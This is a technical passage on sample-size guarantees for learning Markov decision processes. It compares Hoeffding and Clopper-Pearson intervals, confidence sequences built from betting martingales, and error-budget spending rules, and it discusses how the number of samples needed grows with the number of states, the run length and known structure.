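The published results are probably more reliable than their proofs. Kueffner and colleagues looked for a case in which the existing implementations based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably and found none, because the inequality is so conservative. For a fair coin, a 95% Hoeffding interval misses the true probability only about 0.7% of the time at any one large sample size. By the union bound, the chance that it misses in at least one of seven such checks is therefore below 5%. The swings predicted by the law of the iterated logarithm also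 grow extremely slowly relative to the interval's width, reaching its half-width only at about e⁴⁰, or 2 × 10¹⁷, tosses.

Stopping once a single Hoeffding interval reaches a chosen width does not break the guarantee, provided the interval is not cut off at 0 or 1. Its width then depends only on N, so the rule in effect fixes N in advance. The width of a value interval, however, generally depends on the outcomes as well.

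Clopper-Pearson intervals have much less slack than Hoeffding intervals. Kueffner and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Frey, who weighted every possible stopping time by its probability and showed that a loop with Clopper-Pearson intervals falls short of its stated confidence for some parameters. Engineers who replace Hoeffding with Clopper-Pearson in an old loop to save samples would also remove the slack that has been protecting the guarantee.

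The error does not affect a data set of fixed size that the engineer analyses once, so the crossing certificate of 0.906 from 1,000 tries remains valid. The error would have applied if the engineer had found the claim undecided, collected another 1,000 tries for that reason and recomputed the intervals at the full δ.

### Spending the budget over a grid

The simplest fix is to choose a grid of sample sizes n₁ < n₂ < … in advance and divide the allowed error probability δ among them. If the intervals computed at nᵢ use error probability δ/h(i), and the sum of all 1/h(i) is at most 1, then by the union bound the intervals at every grid point are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The 2019 algorithm does this with h(i) = 2ⁱ. Between grid points, the engineer keeps using the intervals already computed, and may intersect all of them.

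For the crossing, suppose the engineer first looks after 1,000 tries, and this first of many possible looks receives half of the budget. The Clopper-Pearson bound then falls from 0.906 to 0.903, which still proves the claim "at least 0.9". If the engineer had also looked after 250, 500 and 750 tries, the look at 1,000 would receive only 1/16 of the budget. The bound would then be 0.895, leaving the claim undecided.

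Halving the budget each round works badly with batches of equal size. In Hoeffding's formula, ln(2/δ_T) and N then both grow linearly with the number of rounds, so the half-width levels off. With 1,000 tries per round, it never falls below √(ln 2 / 2000) = 0.0186. The 2019 experiments used equal batches of 10,000 runs. With halving, the half-width for an action tried once per run could never have fallen below 0.0059.

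A slower spending rule avoids this. With h(i) = π²i²/6, the shares fall as 1/i² and still add up to δ. After a million tries of "cross" in batches of 1,000, the half-width is 0.003, compared with 0.019 under halving. If the grid points also grow exponentially, the intervals shrink even faster, as √(ln ln N / N), and *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) points out that the law of the iterated logarithm rules out any faster rate. But the gaps between looks then grow too, so the engineer may have to collect many more samples than necessary before the next permitted look.

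### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every try, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals are correct. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this guarantee is equivalent to one that holds under every stopping rule, so the engineer may stop for any reason.

Building a confidence sequence with a grid point at every N makes the intervals wider than necessary. The union bound adds up their error probabilities as if no two intervals were ever wrong together, but the intervals after 1,000 and 1,001 tries use almost the same data and tend to be wrong at the same time. A method based on betting avoids most of this extra width.

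Suppose someone claims that the crash probability is q, and a gambler bets against the claim, starting with a capital of 1. Before each try, the gambler uses the earlier tries to predict a crash probability u. A crash multiplies the capital by u/q, and any other outcome multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If the claim is true, the average factor is

q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1.

The gambler's capital then stays constant on average, whatever the predictions. A non-negative process that has this property and starts at 1 is called a test martingale.

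Ville's inequality (1939) states that a test martingale ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes it as extending Markov's inequality from one time to an infinite horizon. It holds because the average capital at any time is still 1 when gamblers stop on reaching 1/δ. If more than a fraction δ of them had stopped, each with at least 1/δ, the average would exceed 1. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) states that most, if not all, constructions of confidence sequences rely on this inequality.

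The engineer imagines one such gambler for every possible q and rejects q once that gambler's capital exceeds 1/δ_T. The values not yet rejected form an interval. The gambler betting against the true q has probability at most δ_T of ever exceeding this threshold, so the true q stays in the interval forever with probability at least 1 − δ_T.

If the gambler predicts u = (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k crashes in n tries, the product of all the factors simplifies. After N tries, the rule is to keep q if a crash probability of q would produce exactly the observed number of crashes with probability at least δ_T/(N + 1). For the crossing, this gives the following intervals.

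| Next state | Clopper-Pearson, one look | Confidence sequence, any number of looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| goal | 0.664 to 0.734 | 0.642 to 0.754 |
| s (stay) | 0.218 to 0.284 | 0.200 to 0.305 |
| crash | 0.035 to 0.069 | 0.027 to 0.083 |

The robust value is 0.886, which is lower than the 0.906 from a single look with Clopper-Pearson but higher than the 0.868 from a single look with Hoeffding. If the observed frequencies stayed the same, the engineer could use the confidence sequence to prove "at least 0.9" after a little over 1,900 tries, about half as many as a single look with Hoeffding would take, and could check after every try.

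Confidence sequences also fix a gap in the proof of the 2019 algorithm. Guided simulation stops choosing actions that have done badly, so the number of times an action is tried, N, depends on earlier outcomes, but the proof treats N as fixed. The intervals in a confidence sequence are correct for every N simultaneously, so they are also correct when N is random.

Another construction, stitching, applies the union bound to exponentially growing blocks of sample sizes and Ville's inequality within each block. Howard and colleagues developed it in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). Stitched intervals shrink at the optimal rate of √(ln ln N / N), faster than the √(ln N / N) rate of the intervals in the table. But this advantage appears only at very large sample sizes. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* reports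 that such bounds tend to be looser at sample sizes that experimenters can reach.

### Testing the value directly

Value iteration needs only the average value of the next state, so Kueffner and colleagues bound that average without first building an interval for each transition. Their value test uses the likelihood-ratio region mentioned earlier, which is defined by the gambler's bets against a whole distribution Q over next states. If the system moves to state r, the gambler's capital is multiplied by U(r)/Q(r), where U is the gambler's predicted distribution. The region contains every Q for which this capital is at most 1/δ.

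The solver then needs the distribution in this region with the lowest average value. Unless all next states have the same value, that distribution has the form

Q(r) proportional to (count of r) / (η + V(r)),

where V(r) is the current value of r and η is a single unknown number. States with low values receive more than their observed share. A smaller η shifts more probability towards them, and the solver finds the smallest permitted η by bisection. (This assumes that every next state has appeared at least once. The paper treats the others separately.)

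Under the same kind of prediction as before, the value test also gives 0.886 for the crossing, which is no improvement. An action with only three next states loses little by splitting its budget, so the test should help more when an action has many.

The old loop divides the budget among the rounds and then among the transitions. Kueffner and colleagues instead divide it among the state-action pairs at the start and run one confidence sequence for each pair. The solver can then update its values after every sample, and better values immediately improve the choice of the next action.

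### The 2026 experiment

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods across 320 model-method combinations. They ran each combination ten times, with a limit of two minutes per run, and counted the samples needed to reach a set precision. To score a method, they divided its sample count on each model by that of the best method on the same model, then took the geometric mean of these ratios over all models. A run that hit the time limit counted as twice the worst result.

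| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Value test | 1.3 |
| Test for each transition, as in the crossing example | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson on an exponential grid for each state-action pair | 1.6 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | 2.2 |
| Old loop, Clopper-Pearson, shares falling as 1/i² | 5.9 |
| Old loop, Clopper-Pearson, halving | 19 |
| 2019 algorithm, reimplemented | 50 |

The 2019 algorithm needed about 38 times as many samples as the value test, and 50 times as many as the best method on each model, which is the paper's headline figure. Much of the 38-fold improvement does not require martingales. Keeping the old loop but using Clopper-Pearson intervals, smaller batches and the slower spending rule reduces the headline figure from 50 to 5.9. Confidence sequences and updates after every sample account for the remaining factor of about 4.5.

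The savings vary widely between models. On a model of a network protocol with 1,038 states, the 2019 algorithm used about 390,000 samples and the value test used 21,000. On a pursuit game with 613 states, the 2019 algorithm used 10 million and the value test used 317,000. On the pacman model, the old loop with Clopper-Pearson and the slower spending rule needed 34,000 samples, fewer than the 47,000 the value test needed. The value test also timed out on one model, and without that model its score would be 1.1.

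Kueffner and colleagues recommend the value test in most cases, because samples from a real system are usually far harder to get than computing time. If samples are extremely easy to get, they suggest a confidence sequence with a simple formula, based on Bernstein's inequality.

### Linearly updated intervals

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* also allows the user to stop at any time, but its main method gives up the statistical guarantee in exchange for fast learning. It starts with a wide interval for each transition and a number n, the strength of the prior, which states how many tries that interval is worth. After N new tries, k of which took the transition, the interval from l to u becomes

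(n·l + k)/(n + N) to (n·u + k)/(n + N),

and n grows by N. The method actually keeps two strengths, initially 5 and 10 in the experiments. It normally uses the larger one. If an observed frequency falls below its interval, the lower ends for that action use the smaller strength and so move faster, and the same applies to the upper ends if a frequency is too high. An interval can therefore widen again when new data contradict it.

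If every transition in the crossing starts with the interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and all 1,000 tries are entered in one update, the interval for the goal then runs from 0.693 to 0.703, and the worst-case value is 0.921. This value is much closer to the estimate of 0.933 than any bound with a guarantee. But it is not a certificate, because the interval's width shrinks as 1/N with the number of tries N, while the error of the observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N. If the true goal probability is 0.7, the interval contains it in only about 24% of experiments with 1,000 tries and about 2.5% of those with 100,000.

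The paper compares linearly updated intervals with Hoeffding-based PAC intervals, point estimates and a modified version of the reinforcement-learning algorithm UCRL2. It uses six test problems: a chain of 30 states, a slippery 10-by-10 grid, aircraft collision avoidance, a choice among 99 gambles and two betting games. Linearly updated intervals led to an optimal policy first on all six, though PAC intervals did about equally well on the chain and the grid. Policies based on point estimates often performed worse than predicted. The three interval methods usually gave conservative predictions.

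UCRL2 was the slowest to find an optimal policy. On the chain, it recovered from early mistakes only after 100,000 runs, while the two other interval methods needed about 100. The paper attributes this to broader exploration, but the formula for its intervals is enough to explain it. The half-width is

√( 14·|S|·ln(2·|A|·t/γ) / N ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, t is the total number of steps so far and γ is the permitted error. On the grid, with 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.01, this exceeds 1 until an action has more than 23,000 tries in a single state. The Hoeffding half-width falls below 1 after seven. UCRL2 does account for repeated looks, through the factor t, but that factor sits inside a logarithm and adds little to the width. Most of the width comes from the factor 14·|S|, so the comparison does not show that valid repeated looks are expensive.

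The PAC intervals in this comparison are not fully sound either. They reuse the budget, and they are centred on an estimate that a prior pulls towards equal probabilities, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the plain observed frequency.

Linearly updated intervals have a clear advantage when the system changes. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the chain's transition probabilities after 100 to 100,000 runs, which made the previously best action the wrong one. Only the linearly updated intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap. Capping the strength of the prior lets new data outweigh old data, and a lower cap made these intervals adapt faster. The researchers left PAC intervals out of this experiment because their guarantee assumes the probabilities stay fixed.

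If the system does not change, an engineer can learn quickly and still get a valid certificate. They can use linearly updated intervals to search for a good policy, checking the results as often as they like. They then choose the number of new samples before collecting them, and compute the policy's robust value once, using Clopper-Pearson intervals built from the new data alone.

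## How does the number of samples grow with the state space and the interval width?

The total number of samples needed grows slightly faster than the number of states, and with the inverse square of the interval width. Bounding a policy's value to a chosen precision can take far more samples, because small errors in the intervals add up over a run.

### Samples for a chosen interval width

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of width w after

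N = 2·ln(2/δ_T) / w²

tries of a state-action pair, where δ_T is one transition's share of the error budget. Take a model with 1,000 states, four actions in each state and five possible next states for each action. It has 20,000 transitions, so with δ = 0.05 each one gets δ_T = 0.0000025. A half-width of 0.01 means w = 0.02, which takes 2·ln(800,000)/0.0004, or about 68,000 tries of each pair. With 4,000 pairs, that makes 272 million tries in all.

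| Model | Tries per pair | Tries in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 68,000 | 272 million |
| Twice as many states | 71,000 | 571 million |
| Half the interval width | 272,000 | 1.09 billion |
| δ = 0.001 instead of 0.05 | 88,000 | 350 million |

Doubling the number of states doubles the number of state-action pairs, and each pair needs 5% more tries because the error budget is split among more intervals. Doubling the number of next states per action would also raise the tries per pair by 5%, but it would add no pairs, because each try counts towards the intervals of all the action's next states. Clopper-Pearson intervals need about 55,000 tries per pair if some next state has a frequency near 1/2, and about 35,000 if the five next states are equally likely.

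These counts assume a known support. In a black box, the engineer must also try each pair often enough to rule out unseen transitions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) includes this source of error in its analysis. With p_min = 0.01, the model has at most 400,000 transitions, and about 1,650 tries of each pair keep the chance of missing any of them below 0.025. This adds little to the 68,000 tries needed for the intervals. With p_min = 0.0001, the same check takes about 190,000 tries per pair, which is more than the intervals need.

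### How errors add up along a run

Fix a policy and take two models with transition probabilities p and q, such as the observed frequencies and nature's choice. Let V and W be the policy's values in these models. In any state where the run has not yet ended,

V(s) − W(s) = Σ p(s′)·[V(s′) − W(s′)] + Σ [p(s′) − q(s′)]·W(s′).

The first sum is the average difference in value one step later, and the second is the error from the current step. Applying the equation again at s′, and at every state after it, turns the whole difference into a sum of one-step errors. Each state's error is multiplied by the expected number of visits to that state in the model p.

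A one-step error is at most half the L1 distance between the two distributions. Replacing p with q moves exactly that much probability from some next states to others, and W lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

|V − W| ≤ (expected number of steps before the run ends) × (largest half L1 distance in any state).

For the crossing, a run takes 1/0.75 = 1.333 steps on average, and nature moves 0.0489 of the probability from goal to crash. The bound is 1.333 · 0.0489 = 0.065, which is exactly the gap between the estimate of 0.933 and the robust value of 0.868. The bound is tight because nature moves probability from a state of value 1 to a state of value 0.

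Longer runs make the bound much weaker. In the model with 1,000 states, a half-width of 0.01 allows the probabilities of two of the five next states to fall by 0.01 each while two others rise by the same amount, which moves 0.02 of the probability at every step. If a policy takes 50 steps on average, the bound on the value error is 50 · 0.02 = 1. In the worst case, then, 272 million samples don't narrow the range of possible values at all. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes intervals 100 times narrower and 10,000 times as many samples, about 2.7 trillion.

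### Rare exits

Suppose the robot at the crossing usually fails to move, so that both exit probabilities are a tenth of what they were, at 0.07 for the goal and 0.005 for a crash. The value is still 0.933, but a run now takes 13.3 steps on average. This table shows the robust value if the observed frequencies match these probabilities.

| Tries | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.281 | 0.796 |
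| 10,000 | 0.727 | 0.902 |
| 100,000 | 0.868 | 0.924 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires 100 times as much data to get back to 0.868. The run is ten times longer, so each interval must be ten times narrower, and the number of samples grows with the square of that factor.

With Clopper-Pearson, ten times as many tries nearly restore the earlier value of 0.906. These 10,000 tries contain the same 700 arrivals and 50 crashes as the original 1,000, and Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrower for such rare outcomes. An engineer who models a system with short time steps, so that little happens in each, therefore gains much more from Clopper-Pearson than the 22% average saving measured for learning every transition to a fixed width.

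### The number of next states

Suppose an action has k equally likely next states, half with value 1 and half with value 0. If every interval has half-width c, then in the worst case the probability of each value-1 state falls by c and that of each value-0 state rises by c, which gives an L1 error of k·c. The half-width from Hoeffding's inequality shrinks as 1/√N, so this error is of order k/√N.

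Intervals that take the variance into account have half-widths of about z·√(p/N), where z is the normal quantile for the transition's share of the budget. The square roots of k probabilities that sum to 1 add up to at most √k, so the L1 error is of order √(k/N). This scaling holds for Clopper-Pearson intervals and for the intervals in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which come from an inequality by Maurer and Pontil that uses the variance estimated from the data. That paper splits the budget over next states, state-action pairs and model updates.

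The next table shows how many tries limit the probability that nature can move to 0.05, for a single action with δ = 0.05.

| Method | 10 next states | 100 next states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding intervals | 30,000 | 4.1 million |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals | 7,100 | 120,000 |
| L1 ball | 2,000 | 14,500 |
| Hoeffding on the average next value | 740 | 740 |

The last row applies only if the engineer knows the values of the next states before sampling. Each sample then gives one number between 0 and 1, and the engineer only has to estimate the average of these numbers, however many next states there are. In practice the engineer doesn't know the values in advance, because they depend on the same unknown probabilities.

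One formula combines the effects of k and run length. Let m be the average value of the next state. Nature's changes to the probabilities sum to zero, so they change this average by Σ [q(s′) − p(s′)]·[V(s′) − m]. With half-widths of z·√(p/N), the change is at most z·√(k·Var/N), where Var is the variance of the next state's value.

Over a whole run, these variances cannot all be large. The value of the current state is the probability that the run will still succeed. It starts at V and ends at 0 or 1, so the variances of the single steps add up, on average, to V(1 − V), which is at most 1/4. If runs take τ steps on average and every pair has N tries, the gap between the estimated value and the robust value is therefore at most about

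z·√( k·τ·V(1 − V) / N ).

The approximation holds when the intervals are narrow. For the original crossing, it gives a gap of 0.038, while the actual gap with Clopper-Pearson intervals is 0.027. For the model with 1,000 states and runs of 50 steps, it gives about 14 million tries per pair for a precision of 0.01, compared with 680 million from the Hoeffding calculation. The number of tries per pair grows as k²·τ² with Hoeffding intervals and as k·τ with intervals that account for the variance.

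### How close is this to the best possible?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out the minimax rate, which is the number of samples that the best algorithm needs on the hardest model of a given size. In their standard problem, each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, so the total discounted reward is at most H = 1/(1 − γ). They assume a generative model, which is a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state.

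*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of S·A·H³/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions per state. Azar, Munos and Kappen established this rate in 2013. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang showed in 2020 that simply estimating the model and planning in it achieves this rate for a wide range of ε.

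If ε is measured as a fraction of the largest possible total H, which makes it comparable to a probability, the rate becomes S·A·H/ε². It then grows linearly with the horizon, like the Clopper-Pearson count above, while Hoeffding intervals need about τ times as many samples. The rate also has no factor for the number of next states. S·A·H/ε² samples can be enough to choose a good policy even when they are too few to estimate every transition distribution well, because planning needs only one average per state-action pair. An interval certificate bounds every probability separately, which increases the number of samples by roughly another factor of k.

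A minimax rate omits constants, so an engineer cannot use it as a certificate. It does show how much a better method could reduce the number of samples.

### Rates for robust MDPs

Recent work extends these rates to robust MDPs, where the uncertainty set serves a different purpose. The designer fixes the set's radius σ in advance, for example to allow for changes in the environment, and uses the samples only to estimate its center. Learned intervals instead narrow as data accumulate.

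Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, determine how the number of samples grows for long-run average reward and uncertainty sets that limit the L1 distance. The rate depends on the bias span, which measures how much more reward the best starting state earns than the worst before reward settles to the long-run average. Without robustness, learning takes S·A·H₀/ε² samples, where H₀ is the span in the true model. With robustness and high precision, H₀ is replaced by min(H₀, H_σ) + σ·H_σ², where H_σ is the span under the worst case. If both spans are 100, a radius σ of 0.001 adds 10% to the number of samples, and a radius of 0.1 multiplies it by 11. If ε is large compared with σ·H₀, the extra term disappears. The bounds for earlier algorithms grew with the square of a robust span.

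For discounted rewards, the number of samples needed depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. *ORVIT* (2025) cites a near-optimal rate of S·A·(1 + σ)·H⁴/ε² for sets based on the chi-square distance, which weights each squared difference by the inverse of the estimated probability. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, this is 200 times the ordinary rate.

Uncertainty sets based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence have been harder to analyze. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that the best earlier upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of order max(H/p, H²), where p is the smallest positive transition probability. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, that factor is about 100,000. They tighten both bounds, and their lower bound holds for every radius.

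### Reaching rarely visited states

Without a generative model, every run starts from the initial state. If one run in 1,000 reaches a certain state, collecting 68,000 samples of each of its four actions takes about 272 million runs. With a generative model, about the same number of single samples covered the whole MDP.

For the value of a fixed policy from the initial state, this effort is usually unnecessary. In the sum of one-step errors, a state with an average of 0.001 visits per run contributes at most 0.001, even if nothing is known about what happens there. More generally, n runs give a state with d visits per run about n·d tries. Its contribution to the gap is then at most about

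d · z·√( k·Var / (n·d) ) = z·√( k·d·Var / n ),

which shrinks as d gets smaller. Added up over all S states, the gap is at most about z·√(k·S·V(1 − V)/n). The run length τ drops out because longer runs also supply more data.

Finding the best policy is harder, because a state that is rare under one policy may be common under a better one. If 20 states in a row each have two actions, one that leads forward and one that leads back to the start, picking actions at random gets through all 20 in about one attempt in a million. Most algorithms solve this by favoring actions with high upper bounds, including the 2019 algorithm of Ashok and colleagues.

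With this kind of exploration, starting every run from the initial state need not add a separate term for rare states to the number of samples. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a rate of S·A·H³/ε² for learning from runs of H steps. *ORVIT* also matches the chi-square rate without a generative model. These rates concern the value from the initial state, and a tight bound from every state still requires enough data in every state.

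### Bounds for temporal logic

Any advance bound for properties of endless runs needs extra knowledge about the system, and three published bounds assume different things.

| Method | Samples per pair, without constants and logarithms | Extra knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and Topcu | S²·T²/ε² | mixing time T and the support |
| Perez and colleagues | S²·T²/ε² | recurrence time T |
| Delayed Q-learning | S²/(ε²·p_min^(2S)) before each update | p_min |

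Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, prove that if every transition probability is estimated to within ε/(S·T), every policy's estimated chance of success within T steps is accurate to within ε. They choose T so that the optimal policy's chance within T steps is within ε of its chance over an endless run. The final policy is then within 3ε of the best. The size of the automaton affects computing time but not the number of samples, because all copies of a system state in the product share the same transition probabilities, though the property can still affect T.

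On a model with eight states and T = 15, the algorithm took 55,321 steps to reach a final precision of 0.05, 136,403 for 0.02 and 274,968 for 0.01. Halving the error from 0.02 to 0.01 only doubled the steps, although the theory predicts four times as many. The discrepancy comes from a mistake in the rule that decides when a transition counts as known, which multiplies the critical value by the variance of the estimate instead of the standard deviation. For a precision of 0.01, a transition with probability 1/2 passes this rule after about 17,600 tries. At that point the half-width of its interval is about 0.007, but the theorem requires 0.000028, which would take about 1.2 billion tries. The policies in the experiment were nevertheless optimal or within 0.005 of optimal, so the theorem's requirement is far stricter than this model needs.

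Perez and colleagues use the recurrence time instead. It is the smallest T such that, under every policy that depends only on the current state, a run of length T visits every state of some inescapable set at least twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. Their algorithm tries each pair

ln(2/δ′) / (2ε′²) times, with ε′ = ε/(S·T) and δ′ = δ/(S·A),

and returns a policy within 6ε of the best. Their bound on the total number of steps with a policy worse than 9ε grows as S³·A·T³/ε⁴.

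In the paper's grid-world example, a robot must visit two cells repeatedly while avoiding a trap. With 12 product states, four actions, T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires 71 million samples of each state-action pair, or 3.4 billion in total. The proof does not split δ′ among an action's next states. With three next states, doing so would raise the count to 83 million per pair. Even with this many samples, the guarantee is loose, since 6ε is 0.3. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy observed was optimal.

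Much of this sample count comes from assuming that an action can lead to any of the S states. In the grid world, an action has at most three next states, so an error of ε′ in each probability shifts at most ε′ of probability in total, rather than S·ε′. The half-L1 bound therefore allows ε′ = ε/T, which reduces the number of tries from 71 million to about 500,000.

If T is unknown, Perez and colleagues bound it using p_min and the number of states. For the grid world, with p_min = 0.2, that bound is about 22 billion steps, although the true recurrence time is 19. Since the number of samples grows with T², the bound is useless in practice.

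### The delayed Q-learning bound

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, revise their 2014 method for reachability, which extends an algorithm called delayed Q-learning. It does not estimate transition probabilities. For each state-action pair, it stores an upper and a lower bound on the value, and changes a bound only after averaging the values of many sampled next states. The delay is

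ln(8ξ/δ) / (2ε̄²) samples, with ε̄ = ε·p_min^S / (6S),

where ξ is a bound on the number of attempted updates. The algorithm stops with a correct answer, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of steps polynomial in the number of actions, 1/ε and p_min^(−S). (Here p_min also includes a division by the number of actions available in a state.) The number of steps can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states.

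The crossing has three states. With p_min = 0.05 and a precision of 0.1, the first update would take about 23 trillion tries of "cross". Meggendorfer and colleagues call the number of samples astronomical. Hoeffding intervals reach the same precision after about 1,700 tries.

In some models, the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the number of states. If each of S states in a row leads forward with probability p_min and otherwise back to the start, a run takes on the order of p_min^(−S) steps to get through them, so any method that samples from the initial state needs about that many. Delayed Q-learning, however, sets its delay for this worst case on every model, including easy ones. Brázdil and colleagues present the method mainly as a proof that guaranteed upper and lower bounds are possible with so little stored information.

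The revision also corrects the 2014 proof, which applied a Chernoff bound to events that were not independent. The original delayed Q-learning paper made a similar mistake with Hoeffding's inequality.

### Why not simply run the policy?

An engineer who has already chosen a policy can run it many times and count the successes. Each run is an independent trial that succeeds with probability equal to the policy's value, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For a precision of ±0.01 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(2/0.05)/(2 · 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs, while Clopper-Pearson requires about 9,700. Budde and colleagues note that this method needs only constant memory, while a learned model can need memory proportional to the square of the number of states.

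In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) run a policy on a sample of tasks and derive a bound on how likely it is to perform well on a new task from the same source. The number of states does not appear in the calculation, so they can certify trained policies in continuous, high-dimensional environments. They point out that, unlike theirs, certificates based on learned finite-state models depend on the complexity of the model.

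A learned model can need far more runs than direct testing. With direct testing, the half-width after n runs is about z·√(V(1 − V)/n). The corresponding bound for a learned model has an extra factor of √(k·S), where k·S is the number of transitions the policy can take, and a larger z, because the error budget is split. A learned model can therefore need at least k·S times as many runs. For the model with 1,000 states and five next states per action, the formula gives about 240 million runs, compared with 9,700 for direct testing.

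In the grid world of Perez and colleagues, testing one policy would take 600 runs of 19 steps for an error of at most 0.1 at 90% confidence. Their learning algorithm collects billions of samples, although it also has to find the policy. Known structure and the confidence sequences of the previous section both reduce the number of samples needed to learn a model, but in general that number still depends on the number of transitions.

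### When a learned model is worth the cost

The bound from a learned model covers every policy at once, whereas testing M policies directly takes M separate batches of runs, each with an error budget of δ/M. By the variance formula, modelling all 4,000 pairs in the example takes about 55 billion steps for a precision of 0.01 and runs of 50 steps. Testing 20,000 policies directly to the same precision takes about as many. The two methods need equal numbers of steps when there are as many policies as transitions, because each policy then gets the same share of the error budget as a transition would.

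Few engineers need guarantees for 20,000 policies. They can search for a good policy by any method, even one without guarantees, and then test the policy they find on fresh runs. This gives a valid bound for that policy but does not show whether a much better one exists. The example has 4^1000 (about 10^602) policies that depend only on the current state, so testing them all is impossible. A learned model gives an upper bound on what any policy can achieve, which an engineer needs to show that a policy is close to the best or that no policy can meet the requirement.

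The need to check many properties is a weaker reason to build a model, because the same runs can test all of them. For 100 properties of one policy, fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 41,500 runs, compared with 18,400 for one property. A model helps more if the properties require different policies, or if someone adds properties after seeing the data.

A model is also useful when the engineer cannot run the policy, perhaps because a failure would be dangerous or because the only data are logs from an older controller. Transition counts do not depend on why the old controller chose an action, so the engineer can use them to bound the value of a new policy. The number of samples needed depends on how well the logs cover the new policy's choices. If the old controller chose an action in only 1% of its visits to a state, 1,000 tries of that action take 100,000 visits. Theoretical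 bounds for fixed data sets include a coverage coefficient for this reason. For KL sets, *ORVIT* cites an upper bound that is proportional to this coefficient and grows exponentially with the horizon H.

Finally, direct testing has difficulty with properties that no finite run can settle. If the property is reaching a goal, the tester can cut off a long run and count it as a failure. Schnitzer and colleagues show that a lower bound stays valid under such cut-offs whenever the measured performance can only improve as the run continues. A property such as "visit the charger infinitely often" has no such partial score, so the tester must recognize when a run has entered a set of states it can never leave, which requires knowing T, p_min or the support. Budde and colleagues add that this check uses part of the error budget and may require storing every visited state, in which case testing no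 longer runs in constant memory. In a learned interval model with known support, the graph search finds these sets without further sampling.

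## Can known structure reduce the number of samples?

The sample counts in the previous section apply when every transition probability is a separate unknown. Engineers usually know more about their system. They may know which transitions exist, which probabilities are equal, or which parts of the system move independently, and each of these facts reduces the number of unknowns to estimate.

### Savings from the transition graph

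An action with one possible next state needs no interval, because the probability is 1. An action with two next states needs one interval. If p lies between 0.2 and 0.3, then 1 − p lies between 0.7 and 0.8, so the two intervals are either both correct or both wrong. For "cross" and "detour", the engineer can therefore split the error budget over four intervals instead of five. This works less well with three next states, because computing the third probability from the other two combines their errors and makes its interval twice as wide.

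The property allows much larger savings. Meggendorfer and colleagues skip every transition whose exact probability cannot affect the best chance of reaching the goal. Suppose the crossing is part of a small warehouse:

- The robot starts in a hall with three cells. In each cell, "roam" leads to any of the three.
- In the third cell, "approach" always leads to s.
- In s, "cross" leads to a yard, back to s or to a crash.
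- In the yard, "park" leads to bay 1, to bay 2 or back to the yard. Both bays count as the goal.

| Part | Transitions | Intervals needed | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| roam | 9 | 0 | end component |
| approach | 1 | 0 | one next state |
| cross | 3 | 3 | |
| park | 3 | 0 | always ends at the goal |

The hall is an end component, so all its cells have the same best value as s, whatever the positive probabilities of "roam" are. In the yard, each attempt to park has some chance of success, so the robot eventually parks with probability 1 and the yard has value 1.

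If the engineer gives each of the 15 uncertain transitions its own Clopper-Pearson interval, the 1,000 tries of "cross" guarantee a value of 0.899 from the hall. The intervals for the hall and the yard use up four fifths of the error budget, although they don't affect the value as long as their lower ends are above zero. If the engineer analyses the graph first, only the other three intervals share the budget, and the guarantee rises to 0.906, which proves the claim "at least 0.9".

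The argument about end components holds for the best policy and for properties without a time limit. If the robot had to reach the goal within ten steps, the probabilities inside the hall would matter. They would also matter for a given policy under which the robot leaves the hall by different doors depending on where it is.

### Treating several steps as one

The engineer can also merge a region of the model into a single step if every run eventually leaves the region. The value then depends only on where runs leave it. For each entry state and each way of choosing actions inside the region, the engineer estimates the probability of each exit.

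State s is such a region, with the yard and the crash as its exits. With two exits, only one probability has to be estimated with an interval. The engineer therefore counts 700 successes in the 750 tries that left s, assigns the whole error budget to that one interval and gets a guarantee of 0.913. Merging lets the engineer use the simpler calculation from the first section inside a larger model. If the region is the whole model and the policy is fixed, merging amounts to testing the policy directly.

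The number of estimates can grow quickly in a search for the best policy, since ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 combinations of choices. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore merge a region only if this leaves fewer probabilities to learn. In their experiments, merging states that have a single predecessor sometimes halved the number of samples, but they found no loop of several states that was worth merging. In regions with rare exits, a single sample can also take a very large number of steps.

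### How much the graph saved in experiments

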